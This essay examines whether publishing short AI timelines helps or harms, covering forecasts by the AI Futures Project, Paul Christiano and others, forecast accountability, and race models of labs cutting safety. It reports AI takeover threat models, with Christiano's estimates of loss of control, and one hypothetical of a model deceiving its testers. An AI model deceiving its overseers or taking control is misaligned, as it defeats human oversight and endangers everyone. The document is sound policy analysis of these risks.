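# Publicizing Short AI Timelines: Credibility and Race Risks

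## What a timeline claim says and who hears it

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability. Usually the level is artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as skilled people, though definitions vary and forecasts depend on which one is used. A short timeline puts AGI, or a comparable milestone, within about five years. Forecasters, researchers and the heads of AI companies now state short timelines in public. Even people who agree that the technology is dangerous disagree about whether publicizing short timelines reduces the danger.

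On 10 November 2026, the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the widely read scenario *AI 2027*, announced that an intelligence explosion looked likely for 2027 after all. (An intelligence explosion is rapidly accelerating AI progress caused by AI systems improving their successors.) In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "Superhuman AI Researcher" would probably arrive that year. They mean, roughly, AI so good at research that a company would sooner fire all its human researchers than do without it. Their forecast was influenced most by a report from the research group METR on the pace of work at the AI company Anthropic. They also concluded that the industry should pause, or at least slow down, and that an international agreement should follow.

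Some critics objected to the forecast itself. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI fall far short of the charts behind talk of imminent superintelligence. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz thought the group had moved in the right direction but too far, and put the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 at somewhat under 50%. Mother Jones, surveying the dispute, pointed to OpenAI research with richer data than METR's report, which found only a small speed-up on a similar measure.

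A different complaint, which predates the November forecast, is about publicizing forecasts rather than making them. Gary Marcus argued in *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity* in March 2026 that people who shout that AGI is near want to slow AI down but have only sped it up. In September, he wrote in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* (Marcus, 2026) that constant attention to end-of-the-world stories "has made the situation worse". Either Naam or Marcus could be right without the other being right.

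### Milestone, probability, date, condition

A complete timeline claim has four parts. In the AI Futures Project's claim, the milestone is the Superhuman AI Researcher, the probability is "likely", the date is the end of 2027, and the condition is "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown".

The condition is the part that listeners drop most easily, and here it does a lot of work. The forecasters are asking for a slowdown. If they get one, and 2028 begins with no such system in sight, their forecast will not have failed, but anyone who remembers only the year will think that it did. (There is also room for an argument about how much slowing counts as "substantial".)

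The same forecasters can give different answers on the same day for different milestones. Lifland and colleagues also forecast "Top-Expert-Dominating AI", which beats top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. They put the chance of that before 2028 at 35% to 65%. So a reader who asks when AI will do AI research hears "probably next year", while one who asks when it will do all office work hears roughly even odds of that happening before 2028. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel uses a milestone similar to Top-Expert-Dominating AI. According to The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap*, he predicts AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030. The prediction, as quoted there, includes a milestone and a date but no probability or condition.

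The date in a timeline claim also depends on the probability attached to it. In February 2026 Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave 90% odds that what he calls a "country of geniuses" in a data centre would exist within ten years. In the same interview, according to Zvi (2026) in *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, he expected it within a few years and possibly that same year. These forecasts are consistent, because the date by which someone is nearly certain of an event is later than the date by which they merely expect it. But a headline writer could honestly have reported either "2036" or "this year" from the same interview.

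How much the choice of milestone matters depends on whether someone expects an intelligence explosion. Zvi lists several milestones people may mean when they give a timeline: a system with some particular capability, an effect in the physical world, AI research that goes on without humans, a point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, a visible takeover, and everyone's death. People who expect an explosion think the later milestones follow quickly from the earlier ones, and may switch between them without much loss. People who doubt it think the later ones could be decades away from the earlier ones, or never come, so switching between them seems deceptive to them.

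Some claims have no usable milestone. When Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk spoke of having reached "the singularity", Marcus complained in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity* that, as far as he knew, none of the executives using the word had defined it. Amodei gave a number and a deadline when he forecast that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, but he didn't specify whose code. He says the forecast came true at Anthropic, while Zvi, who is generally sympathetic to him, calls it clearly wrong.

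### Paul Christiano's warnings of November 2026

Paul Christiano's three public lectures in Toronto on 9–11 November show how a careful speaker handles the four parts. Christiano helped to invent reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model on people's judgements of its answers and made today's chatbots possible. He later headed safety work at the US government's main AI agency, and in September 2026 he joined the board of the OpenAI Foundation. Semafor's *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026) described him as a longstanding believer that AI would take off fairly gradually and be made safe, which is one reason people noticed when he changed his tone. It is hard to say exactly how far he has moved. In the episode summary for a 2023 interview, *Paul Christiano*, Patel gives Christiano's timelines as 15% by 2030 and 40% by 2040 but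 does not say what event these probabilities refer to.

Christiano (2026), in *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm*, begins with what he calls his most important sentence, that he sees "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He defines a takeover as a situation in which AI systems pursue their own goals and are in charge on Earth as humans are now, and in which Donald Trump could no more stop them than a private citizen could stop the US military.

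He is much less willing to give a probability. He says he has no quantitative model and no reference class of similar events, and that "any number we give is an expression of someone's subjective opinion". He still estimates that if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could, the world would face "something like a coin flip of an AI takeover". He hopes the real probability is much lower, because he does not expect them to take the fastest path. Even "with realistic policy responses", he thinks the risk "remains exceptionally high". He adds that there is "meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months", while much of the three-year risk lies further out. He was speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

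Three sources give numbers from outside the lectures. *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (Zvi, 2026) quotes several from an interview that Christiano gave the same month. Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026) repeats two from September, via the technology site Gizmodo. Dir.bg's *Член на борда на OpenAI* (2026), a Bulgarian report that draws on the site Futurism, gives another, which is second-hand and deserves less weight.

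| Event | Horizon | Probability | Condition | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takeover | Three years | "High risk" | Realistic policy responses | Christiano |
| AI takeover | None given | "Something like a coin flip" | Developers take the fastest, easiest path | Christiano |
| Superintelligence exists | One year | About 1 in 3 | Current path, no slowing | Zvi |
| Loss of control | One year | "More like a 10% risk than a 1% risk" | None stated | Zvi |
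| Loss of control | One year | Significantly more than 10% | Full speed, no precautions that slow developers much | Zvi |
| Catastrophic loss of control (September) | One year; three years | 4%; 15% | None reported | Infobae |
| Misaligned AI makes normal life impossible | One year | "Maybe 20%" | None reported | Dir.bg |

These figures are less inconsistent than they look. The 20% covers a wider event, since it includes collateral damage, and the coin flip applies to a path Christiano does not expect. But the one-year figure for losing control seems to have risen a good deal between September and November. He told his audience that the previous three to six months had been extremely alarming, so he may have changed his mind, but estimates this rough could also shift that much without new evidence.

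People began dropping the conditions almost immediately. Rob Wiblin, who admires Christiano and introduced the published text of his lectures, first puts the risk at perhaps 50% without significant extra precautions. A few lines later he writes of driving "this risk down from 50%", leaving out the condition. Dir.bg's headline states that people will be dead or enslaved within a year. The 20% figure appears in the line below, and the article later identifies it as Christiano's personal estimate.

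People who repeat a timeline claim sometimes change the milestone too. In October, Christiano spoke of a "real chance", over six to 18 months, of AI systems that humanity would struggle to defeat *if* they wanted to escape its control, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"*. Freedom Bunker's *That's Terrifying* (2026) quotes Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who hosts the lectures, reducing the message to "this stuff might happen in the next 18 months" shortly before he was due to brief the leaders of the European Union. In his preceding sentences, the "stuff" was AI getting smarter than people, which is a different event from a takeover.

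### Who hears it

A lecture in Toronto or a blog post reaches many audiences at once, and they can act on it in very different ways.

Members of the public can vote, protest, write to a representative or change jobs. Wiblin asks his readers to make a full-time career change if they can, and otherwise to speak loudly and frankly in public. AI company employees, a small part of that public, have unusual leverage because they can drop a project or refuse to work on it. Within about five weeks, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that urges people to work on AI risk, published posts with the same urgency for several groups (*Archive*, 2026). In separate posts, it told lab staff to reconsider their current projects, set out a plan for the new Congress, and offered projects to people who feel powerless.

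Legislators who hear a short timeline can restrict the technology. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar put their names to a Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in September 2026. Legislators can also decide that their country must get there first and that rules would get in the way. National security officials face a starker version of that choice. They can open talks with a rival government, tighten controls on chip exports, or claim the technology for the military. Marcus thinks the last of these has already happened in Washington, and he partly blames years of being told that AI was the hinge of history.

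For investors, a warning that AI may soon automate all white-collar work also describes an enormous market. Anthropic went public in the same month as Christiano's lectures. Zvi marked the day in *AI #195*, where he wrote that we might have AI able to do all remote work or overthrow governments within a year, then added, "We also might not." Investors only need the first possibility to be plausible, since a modest chance of owning part of such a company may be worth paying for. Someone deciding whether to leave a career or halt an industry might reasonably want a higher probability.

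Rival laboratories and states can treat a predicted date as a reason to agree on a pause or as a deadline to beat. Lifland and colleagues clearly want the pause. They also write that if an American company trains a Superhuman AI Researcher soon, China will probably be able to steal the training recipe, and perhaps the model. They mean this as a reason to stop, but a reader in a defence ministry could take it as a reason to speed up development or to steal the technology.

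### Three questions and four positions

People who argue about timeline claims tend to conflate whether the forecast is accurate, whether announcing it changes behaviour for the better, and what happens to the speaker's standing if the date passes. Lovely gives an example in *Neomajni pesimisti napovedujejo pogubo*. After OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed many users, Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, said that the idea of imminent AGI had been a harmful distraction and was now effectively proven wrong. Krishnan was judging both the effect of the talk and the accuracy of the forecast, and neither judgment follows from the other. An accurate forecast could do harm if it set off a race between governments, and one that predicted a date several years too early could do good if a legislature used the time to set up inspections that it needed later.

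A speaker can lose credibility before the predicted date arrives. In November 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project moved his expected date for AGI to later than 2027. Marcus reports in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed* that Krishnan was angry and felt deceived. The year 2027 was still more than a year away, and Krishnan was reacting to a revision, which forecasters are supposed to make when their evidence changes. A year later the same group moved its dates forward again.

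Four positions have grown up around these questions.

- Forecasters should publish short timelines with dates attached, because governments and the public need the warning and because other people can check a dated forecast.
- People who believe that AGI is near should say less about it, because the news draws in money and rivals and so speeds up the race.
- Those who warn should avoid naming dates that may be missed, because a missed date will make the next warning easier to ignore.
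- Listeners should treat claims of imminence as sales talk, because the companies that build AI profit when people believe them.

One person can hold several of these views, though not both of the first two, which recommend opposite things. Marcus holds the second as a complaint about what has already happened. He also holds the fourth, calling *AI 2027* "practically marketing materials" for companies like OpenAI and Anthropic, although outsiders wrote it. Safety groups face the same suspicion. Infobae relays Gizmodo's observation that some of them raise money and that urgency helps, along with Gizmodo's view that it would be cynical to stop at that explanation. Christiano belongs mostly with those who publish, but he leads with a three-year window rather than a single year and tells his audience that any number is opinion. These precautions suggest that he expects people to quote his forecast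 in 2030.

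## The case for publishing short, dated forecasts

Laws, treaties and safety research can take years, and people who publish short timelines think governments will start too late if they wait for conclusive evidence. Suppose an inspection treaty takes three years to negotiate, and the evidence convinces everyone only one year before AGI arrives. To finish in time, the talks have to begin two years before the evidence is conclusive, when sensible people can still call the warning premature. The introduction to *Daniel Kokotajlo on AI 2027*, an interview recorded in September 2025, makes the same argument about research, saying that nobody knows how to specify what values very powerful AI systems will have and that "we might only have a few more years to figure it out."

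A vague warning could also start the talks, but a date helps people choose between measures. A legislature that expects AGI in 2040 can spend five years building an expert regulator, while one that expects it in 2028 has to work with existing agencies. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, instead wants to delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, forcing AI companies to be more open and spreading power across more companies and countries.

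The group's November 2026 forecast fits the lead-time argument less well than its earlier ones. If a Superhuman AI Researcher will probably arrive by the end of 2027, governments have at most about fourteen months, which is enough time to impose an emergency pause but probably not to negotiate a treaty from scratch. Early forecasts give governments more time to act but rest on the weakest evidence. Lifland and colleagues made a small trade-off of this kind themselves when they published quickly "given the urgency of the topic", warned that their modelling might contain errors, and asked readers to correct them.

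### Jack Clark's dilemma

In March 2025, Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in his newsletter that he wanted to be "more forthright as an individual" about his belief that powerful AI would arrive soon, probably during the current presidency (Clark, 2025, *Import AI 405*). Until then he had argued for "no regret" actions that would help whether it came in 2030 or 2040, such as outside testing of AI systems, better monitoring of the economy, more chip factories and power stations, and better security at AI companies. He thought these would almost certainly be too little if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027.

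If the date turned out to be wrong, Clark would regret the measures that might be enough. Extreme security at AI companies would make life miserable for their staff and slow their work, and the companies might later abandon it in exasperation. Mandatory testing before release would be costly and might provoke a backlash, as he thought the fight over California's AI safety bill SB 1047 had shown. Dramatic public demonstrations of how people could misuse AI might get policymakers to act, but they might also inspire someone to try it, and if the harm never came he would look alarmist. Clark did not resolve the dilemma but asked for a more open conversation about it.

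His two lists show where a date matters. A measure that would be just as useful in 2040 does not need a short timeline to justify it. A published date changes policy when it persuades people to do something they would regret if timelines turned out to be long, and the quality of the forecast matters a great deal for those decisions.

One critic on an online forum found Clark's worries absurd, given that many people at his company think AI might kill everyone. The critic wrote that the way to stop the race is to make policymakers understand what Anthropic's employees fear. Another reader replied that Clark was arguing himself towards the costly actions. The second reader's interpretation of the newsletter is better, although Clark doesn't commit to any of those actions.

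In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi thinks a plan is bad if it would take too long for the crucial events to come in 2027, or if it has no fallback in case they come later. Strict security might pass both tests if companies could easily relax it. A campaign planned only for 2027 would fail the second test.

### Telling the public what insiders believe

The argument from candour is that people who expect AGI soon have a duty to tell the public, whether or not doing so leads to good policy. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, focused her testimony to a Senate hearing in September 2024 on subjects where she saw a gap between the discussion inside leading AI companies and the discussion outside (Toner, 2024, *Written testimony of Helen Toner*).

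Kokotajlo's career illustrates that gap. In 2021 he published a scenario of AI progress up to 2026 and promised a sequel. OpenAI then hired him. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, an Astral Codex Ten post by his co-author Scott Alexander, he could not speculate freely in public while he worked there, and the sequel did not appear. The public heard less from him when he had the best view of the technology. He left in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project to write the sequel.

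Candour also requires forecasters to report the date they believe in rather than the one that will have the most effect, and some readers doubted that *AI 2027* did so. In an online discussion in 2025, one asked whether its writers had honestly expected AGI so soon or had picked a date close enough to scare people. Kokotajlo answered, "Yes, I honestly thought the timeline was that short." He had since moved to a 50% chance of AGI by the end of 2028. When someone asked how he could have changed his mind so soon after publishing in April, he explained that the draft dated from December and pointed to a front-page footnote that put the writers' median dates somewhat later than 2027. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) deny that they are recommending anything and give their goal as "predictive accuracy".

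According to Alexander, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2027 to 2028 while the team was writing. They kept 2027 because it was still the year he thought most likely "(and because it would be annoying to change)". Alexander suggested that readers treat the scenario as being at about the 80th percentile for speed. None of this suggests that anyone chose the date to frighten people, but someone who saw only the title would have thought the team more confident in 2027 than it was. In November 2025 the team added a note to the website to correct that impression.

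### How a 2021 scenario made a reputation

In *What 2026 looks like*, Kokotajlo (2021) wrote a history of the next five years, starting with 2022 and writing each later year as if the previous ones had happened as he described. He thought existing stories about AI disaster needed more detail. Paul Christiano's, for example, contained no dates, durations or numbers. Kokotajlo fully expected events to diverge from his story, and wrote that anyone who held that against him should produce an equally detailed scenario of their own from 2021.

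Much of Kokotajlo's forecast came true. More than a year before ChatGPT, he described chatbots that people enjoyed talking to and intellectuals dismissed as shallow. He also predicted American export controls in a contest with China over chips, and AI systems that improved by running for longer before they answered. He expected AI assistants to begin doing serious paid work in 2026, which was slightly late, since Anthropic's coding agent was already generating revenue at a rate of over $500 million a year by September 2025.

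He also made clear mistakes. He predicted the export controls for 2024 and human-level play at Diplomacy, a negotiation board game, for 2025, but both came in late 2022. He expected AI propaganda to become so powerful that the internet would split into political territories, and he imagined Mormons building a Christian network with its own email program. Astral Codex Ten concedes that the surge in propaganda never came.

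*Evaluating “What 2026 Looks Like” So Far* (2025) grades 35 predictions from the first three years of the scenario.

| Year | Right | Partly right or ambiguous | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 7 | 1 | 1 |
| 2023 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| 2024 | 7 | 4 | 5 |

The rows add up to 19 right, nine partly right and seven wrong. (The totals printed with the original table are slightly off.) The share that was fully right fell from 78% for 2022 to 44% for 2024, as one would expect of predictions further ahead. The marks are rough because the grader spent about an hour on them and relied mostly on intuition. The grader thought Kokotajlo did better on technical questions than on social ones, and was too cautious about what AI would be able to do. His record is therefore better evidence of his judgement of AI systems than of his judgement of how governments will react to them.

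Kokotajlo didn't publish the boldest part of his forecast, so nobody has graded it. In a later comment on *What 2026 looks like*, he explained that his median date for AGI had been about 2029 and that his unfinished chapter on 2027 ended in an AI takeover. He had stopped because he found the takeover hard to write. He thought many readers who expected AGI to take twenty years or more had found the story roughly right without noticing where it was heading. This is good evidence for stating the date of the conclusion outright, because readers accepted steps towards an outcome they would have disputed if he had named it.

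The scenario did build Kokotajlo's reputation. OpenAI hired him about a year after he posted it, and Vice President JD Vance read *AI 2027*, according to Axios. Kokotajlo wrote on the AI Futures Project blog that he testified to a Senate subcommittee in September 2026. But he is one forecaster, and people singled him out after he had done well. They have mostly forgotten the forecasts from 2021 that went badly. A commenter later asked him how much of his advantage came from predicting well and how much from watching the right things when hardly anyone else was. If it was mostly the second, his advantage will have shrunk now that so many people are watching.

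### Specific claims and specific objections

The *AI 2027* team complained that claims about the future are often "frustratingly vague" and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Alexander hoped the scenario would at least get people arguing about specifics, and it did. In 2025 a computational physicist who writes as titotal worked through the code behind the team's forecast of when AI would outperform human programmers, then published a critique almost as long as the technical appendix it examined.

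The forecast relied partly on METR's measurements of the "time horizon", the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by how long the task takes a person. The team gave a lot of weight to the possibility that this length would grow faster than exponentially. titotal replied that METR had only eleven data points, and drew six curves that arguably fitted them. The curves put the arrival of a superhuman programmer anywhere from less than a year away to never. titotal endorsed none of them, and drew them to show how little the data narrowed the range of possible forecasts.

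Lifland and Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in their model and promised to fix most of them. They still thought superhuman programmers by 2027 were a serious possibility, and challenged other people to build a better model. Lifland later added that the corrections might shift their median date significantly. This counts in favour of concrete forecasts, because a general statement that AI may soon be dangerous would have given critics no model or code to check.

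titotal's deeper complaint was about what readers did with the forecast. The worst thing, in titotal's view, was "people taking shoddy toy models seriously and basing life decisions on them". It would be better to look for plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty and to avoid actions that could blow up in one's face.

A writer who works on AI governance accepted many of the technical criticisms but answered that "inaction is just another risky bet". Someone who keeps an ordinary job because they think AGI is far away is also relying on an unstated forecast. The writer found examples of people saving less for a few years or postponing children, and thought these were fair hedges even if AGI took decades. There may be no policy that suits every timeline, because the best preparation for AGI in three years differs from the best preparation for AGI in thirty. The writer conceded that overreacting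 in policy might do more harm than underreacting.

The reply is right that nobody can avoid betting. But it would justify acting on almost any alarming forecast, even a bad one, so it can't show that *AI 2027* deserved much weight. Postponing children for several years isn't always reversible, either. And titotal had not recommended doing nothing. One participant in the debate read the advice as a case for consulting many models and giving this one very little weight. Another asked whether rigour mattered at all, since with so much at stake almost any alarm that went viral was welcome. People who think that have given up the accountability argument, because they would welcome the alarm even if it later proved false.

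### Forecasts that can fail

Kokotajlo and colleagues wanted to risk being publicly wrong so that people could "evaluate years later who was right". For that, a forecast needs a deadline, a probability recorded in advance, and resolution criteria, which are rules for deciding whether the event has happened. One forecaster's prediction of the combined revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI in December 2026, multiplied by twelve, has all of these. The median is $110 billion, with a 20% chance of less than $60 billion and a 20% chance of more than $300 billion. By contrast, a sceptic predicted in 2025 that on 1 January 2030 there would be no AGI and that AGI would "still not be imminent". People could check the first claim if they agreed on a definition of AGI, but they could argue indefinitely about whether AGI was imminent.

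Sometimes outsiders have to supply the criteria that a forecast lacks. Redwood Research, a safety research group, did so for Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI by early 2027. In *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, the writer gives the company some credit for predicting anything, regrets that it offered no intermediate predictions, and tries to restate the claim precisely enough that it could be proved false. Even detailed forecasters can leave room for dispute. When Lifland and Kokotajlo graded their own work in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026), they found that AI's time horizon on coding tasks was growing at 1.04 times the pace predicted by their model, but 0.66 times the pace shown in a graph they had drawn incorrectly.

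Bets help because two people who disagree have to settle the criteria before either will put up money. They also make it costly to exaggerate a probability. Someone who believes an event has a 30% chance should be willing to risk $30 to win $70, and a sceptic who puts it at 3% should gladly take the other side. Someone who bets on a catastrophe and wins may be unable to collect. The two sides can instead bet on earlier milestones, or the sceptic can pay immediately and get back a larger sum if the catastrophe hasn't happened by the agreed date.

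A single missed date is weak evidence against a forecast of 30%. Suppose a reader trusts two forecasters equally, and one gives AGI a 30% chance of arriving this year while the other gives it 3%. If the year ends without AGI, the reader's confidence that the first forecaster has the better model should fall only from 50% to about 42%. After ten such misses on unrelated questions, it should be below 4%. Accountability therefore requires many forecasts on different subjects. Seven of the fifteen quantitative predictions that Lifland and Kokotajlo graded were about computing power, so they averaged the results by category to keep that subject from dominating. The group promises regular revisions in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). These let readers see when it changed its mind, but revising one date five times still gives readers only one outcome to check.

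Collections of short-term predictions do better. *hurtling through 2026* (2026) tracks ten, each with a probability. By August, one had failed. It gave an 80% chance that AI would end the year still unable to play Pokémon, or a similarly difficult game, as well as a typical ten-year-old. A well-calibrated forecaster should miss about one in five predictions made at 80%, so this failure means little until the other nine resolve. Even a good record on games, revenue and benchmarks would leave the largest claim in doubt, because an intelligence explosion would happen at most once and no forecaster can build a record of predicting them. In February 2026, the AI Futures Project guessed that it would still be too early at the end of the year to be highly confident about whether AI would take off in 2027.

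## The argument that announcing AGI draws in investors and rivals

A forecast published to give governments more time also reaches investors. A warning that AGI will probably arrive by 2028 and may be catastrophic gives a legislator a reason to set up inspections, but an investor may believe the date, dismiss the danger and look for shares to buy. In an online discussion, one sceptic of publicizing short timelines imagined such investors rushing in with "briefcases full of cash" and making AGI arrive sooner and more dangerously.

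### From a forecast to an earlier date

According to this argument, a listener becomes convinced that AGI is near but not that it is dangerous, and then invests in building it or starts a company. Rivals notice and speed up, and the extra money and haste make AGI arrive sooner.

Announcing short timelines spreads the belief without the concern only if the forecast is new to listeners and they don't take in the warning. A researcher who had published on short timelines replied to the sceptic that this rarely happens. In the researcher's experience, hardly anyone believes that AI companies will soon be able to impose a global totalitarian state and feels fine about it. Listeners who seem unworried usually believe something milder, such as that AI companies will multiply their revenue by 100 in five years. This suggests that they don't lack concern for others, but the milder belief is still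 an excellent reason to invest. The researcher admitted that the people who get in touch are not a representative sample.

A small change in an investor's beliefs about AGI can change whether she invests. Suppose that shares in an AI company will be worth 100 times their price if AGI arrives by 2030, and nothing otherwise. The investor breaks even if the chance of AGI is 1%, so a forecast that raises her estimate from 0.5% to 2% makes the shares worth buying. But she also needs a way to fund work toward AGI. The same researcher found that venture capitalists excited by short timelines mostly wanted to back start-ups that build products on other companies' models, because few venture funds are large enough to invest in the leading labs.

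Whether rivals speed up when a competitor pulls ahead depends partly on human behaviour. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied 338 people who played a simplified race in pairs. In each round, players chose Safe development, which moved them one step, or Unsafe development, which moved them one and a half steps and gave a higher immediate payoff but raised their risk of a setback if they won or tied. In the fullest analysis, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 times as high after an opponent had done so. Players who had fallen behind also took more risks, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two most detailed analyses.

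Both findings are exploratory. The preregistered hypotheses failed, including the one that players would be more careful when the maximum risk was 90% rather than 60%. The players also risked a setback only to themselves, whereas a lab that causes a catastrophe harms everyone.

A visible lead can also discourage competitors. In October 2022, Sam Altman told OpenAI's board that he wanted to release a model about as capable as GPT-3 that people could run on their own computers, before a competitor did. He thought this would make it "harder for new efforts to get funded", according to an email from the *Musk v. Altman* case that the programmer Simon Willison quotes. Altman was writing about releasing a model, not a forecast. But a potential founder who hears that OpenAI is two years from AGI might reasonably conclude that it is too late to start.

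New investment speeds up AI research only if it buys something researchers lack. If chips and electricity are already scarce, new investors may mostly bid up their prices. Even if the money buys more computing power, AGI may not arrive much sooner. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models the period between AI that automates machine-learning engineering and AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. In the model, labs that devote half their computing power to research take 18 months to get through this period, and labs that devote a quarter take 22.1 months. By the same formula, 10% more computing power for research throughout the period would save about two weeks.

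That estimate assumes that quadrupling research computing power only doubles the pace. It also leaves out the years before the period begins, when an investor might start a new lab rather than enlarge an existing one.

### A race among teams that know the danger

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modeled how far competing teams would cut safety to finish first. Each team has a capability, drawn at random between zero and some maximum, and chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds AI first. The winner's safety level is also its probability of avoiding disaster, so a winner that chose 0.7 has a 30% chance of causing one.

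Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. A team whose rival succeeds gets 1 minus its "enmity" towards that rival. A team with an enmity of 0 doesn't care who wins, while for a team with an enmity of 1, losing the race is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams have an enmity of 1 and capabilities of up to 2, and neither knows even its own capability. If both start from complete safety, a team that lowers its safety level by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by 0.005. But it would have won half the time anyway, and each of those wins now carries a 0.01 chance of disaster, which lowers its chance of winning safely by 0.005. The two effects cancel out, so neither team has a reason to cut safety, and the risk of disaster is zero.

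If each team knows its own capability but not its rival's, a weak team has more reason to take risks, and in equilibrium each team chooses a safety level equal to half its capability. Averaged over all possible capabilities, the risk of disaster is one in three.

If both teams know both capabilities, the risk of disaster depends on the gap between them. If the capabilities are 1.5 and 1.2, the stronger team can raise its safety level only to 0.3, because above that the weaker team could win by dropping all precautions. The risk is then 70%. With a gap of 1 or more, the stronger team could be completely safe. Averaged over all possible gaps, the risk is 42%.

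The formulas give these risks for that case and two others.

| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Three teams, enmity 1, capability up to 2 | 33% | 50% | 53% |
| Two teams, enmity 0.5, capability up to 0.5 | 50% | 78% | 67% |

Adding a third team makes the race more dangerous in all three columns, which supports the worry that forecasts could increase the danger by attracting new founders. (With other values, an extra team can lower the risk if teams know only their own capability.) In the last row, capability matters little compared with cutting corners, and the teams mind less about losing. The race is then safer when everyone knows every team's capability than when each team knows only its own.

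How much a timeline forecast moves the teams between columns depends on what they already know. Armstrong and colleagues thought that AI developers in 2013 were close to the first column, because they knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. A convincing announcement that AGI was near would have given them some information about the difficulty and moved them towards the second column. Today's leading labs can compare their models with their rivals' with each release. A forecast that AGI will arrive in 2028 gives them little information about which of them is ahead.

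The increase in risk from public information also depends on assuming that the team with the highest score always wins. In *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023) relaxed this assumption by letting luck affect a race between two states. They found that public knowledge of capabilities is less risky than private knowledge, except when a small lead makes victory very likely. States compete less when they learn that they are far apart, but cut safety drastically when they learn that they are close. Someone who expects an intelligence explosion probably thinks that a small lead could be decisive, and so has more reason than other people to worry about openness about capabilities.

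Every team in these models knows how dangerous its shortcuts are, and even fully concerned teams can still race. The race would be worse if teams believed AGI was near but weren't concerned about the danger.

### Why rivals may not believe a warning

Warnings are more likely to work in other models. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms choose how fast to develop AI while safety research advances at a fixed rate. In equilibrium, the firms are more likely to hold back when the danger of disaster is greater or when they are more patient. A public forecast could therefore slow them down if it convinced both firms that the danger was greater than they had thought.

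Each firm may still wait for the other to stop first. In *Racing to Ruin* (2026), firms that face a high enough risk relative to their profits want to stop if and only if their rivals stop. When they can't see clearly whether a rival has stopped, they enter a war of attrition. Import AI (2026), Jack Clark's newsletter, covers a model of this kind in which firms with little trust in each other always race until disaster, while those with intermediate trust may either stop at once or race to the end. Better monitoring can make things worse at first, because a firm that can quickly detect whether its rival has stopped loses less by waiting.

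The race also gives a lab reason to doubt its rival's warnings, according to *A model of early warning systems in an AI race*, a paper for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML. In the paper's model, two labs each have a private system for detecting danger. Each decides whether to begin a costly safety project and whether to show its evidence to the other. Suppose the first lab finds signs that its newest model is deceiving its testers and urges both labs to slow down. The second lab suspects exaggeration because it knows the first would gain if only the second slowed down.

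One of the paper's two main results is that labs set their risk threshold for acting too high because they fear losing their place in the race, so even compelling warnings fail to produce joint action. The paper calls this a "hysteresis trap". The other result is that a lab that shares only its most alarming evidence can destroy trust in everything it shares. A warning is most credible when the rival is close to being able to verify the evidence itself.

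Even experts may come to believe that AGI is near without becoming concerned about its dangers. A lab that hears "AGI is near and dangerous" from a competitor can check the first claim by using the competitor's products. It may have no way to check the second, and it has a reason to distrust it. Outside forecasters such as the AI Futures Project attract less of this suspicion because they have no lab to protect, but they also have less of the private evidence that a lab would find persuasive.

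Even an actual accident might not slow the race to AGI, and a forecast would presumably have less effect than an accident. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a winner-takes-all race in which the players learn from a limited disaster that the danger is greater than they thought. They still have nearly the same reason to reach AGI first, and a player who rates its own chances above its rival's may speed up. The disaster slows the race only if it leads to new rules, such as liability, that change what the players stand to gain.

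In Gan's model too, most of the pressure to race comes from the contest for a commercial prize. Three labs racing at full speed face a 75% chance of catastrophe, compared with about 4% under a common rule on research. This gap comes from the contest and from each lab ignoring the harm it does to others. Removing the contest closes more than 90% of the gap if it is removed first, and 65% on average across both orders of removal. But Gan sets the strength of the contest so that the labs race as fast as he assumed they would, so these figures are only illustrative. On this account, announcements do the most harm when they make the prize look larger or closer.

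### How DeepMind and OpenAI began

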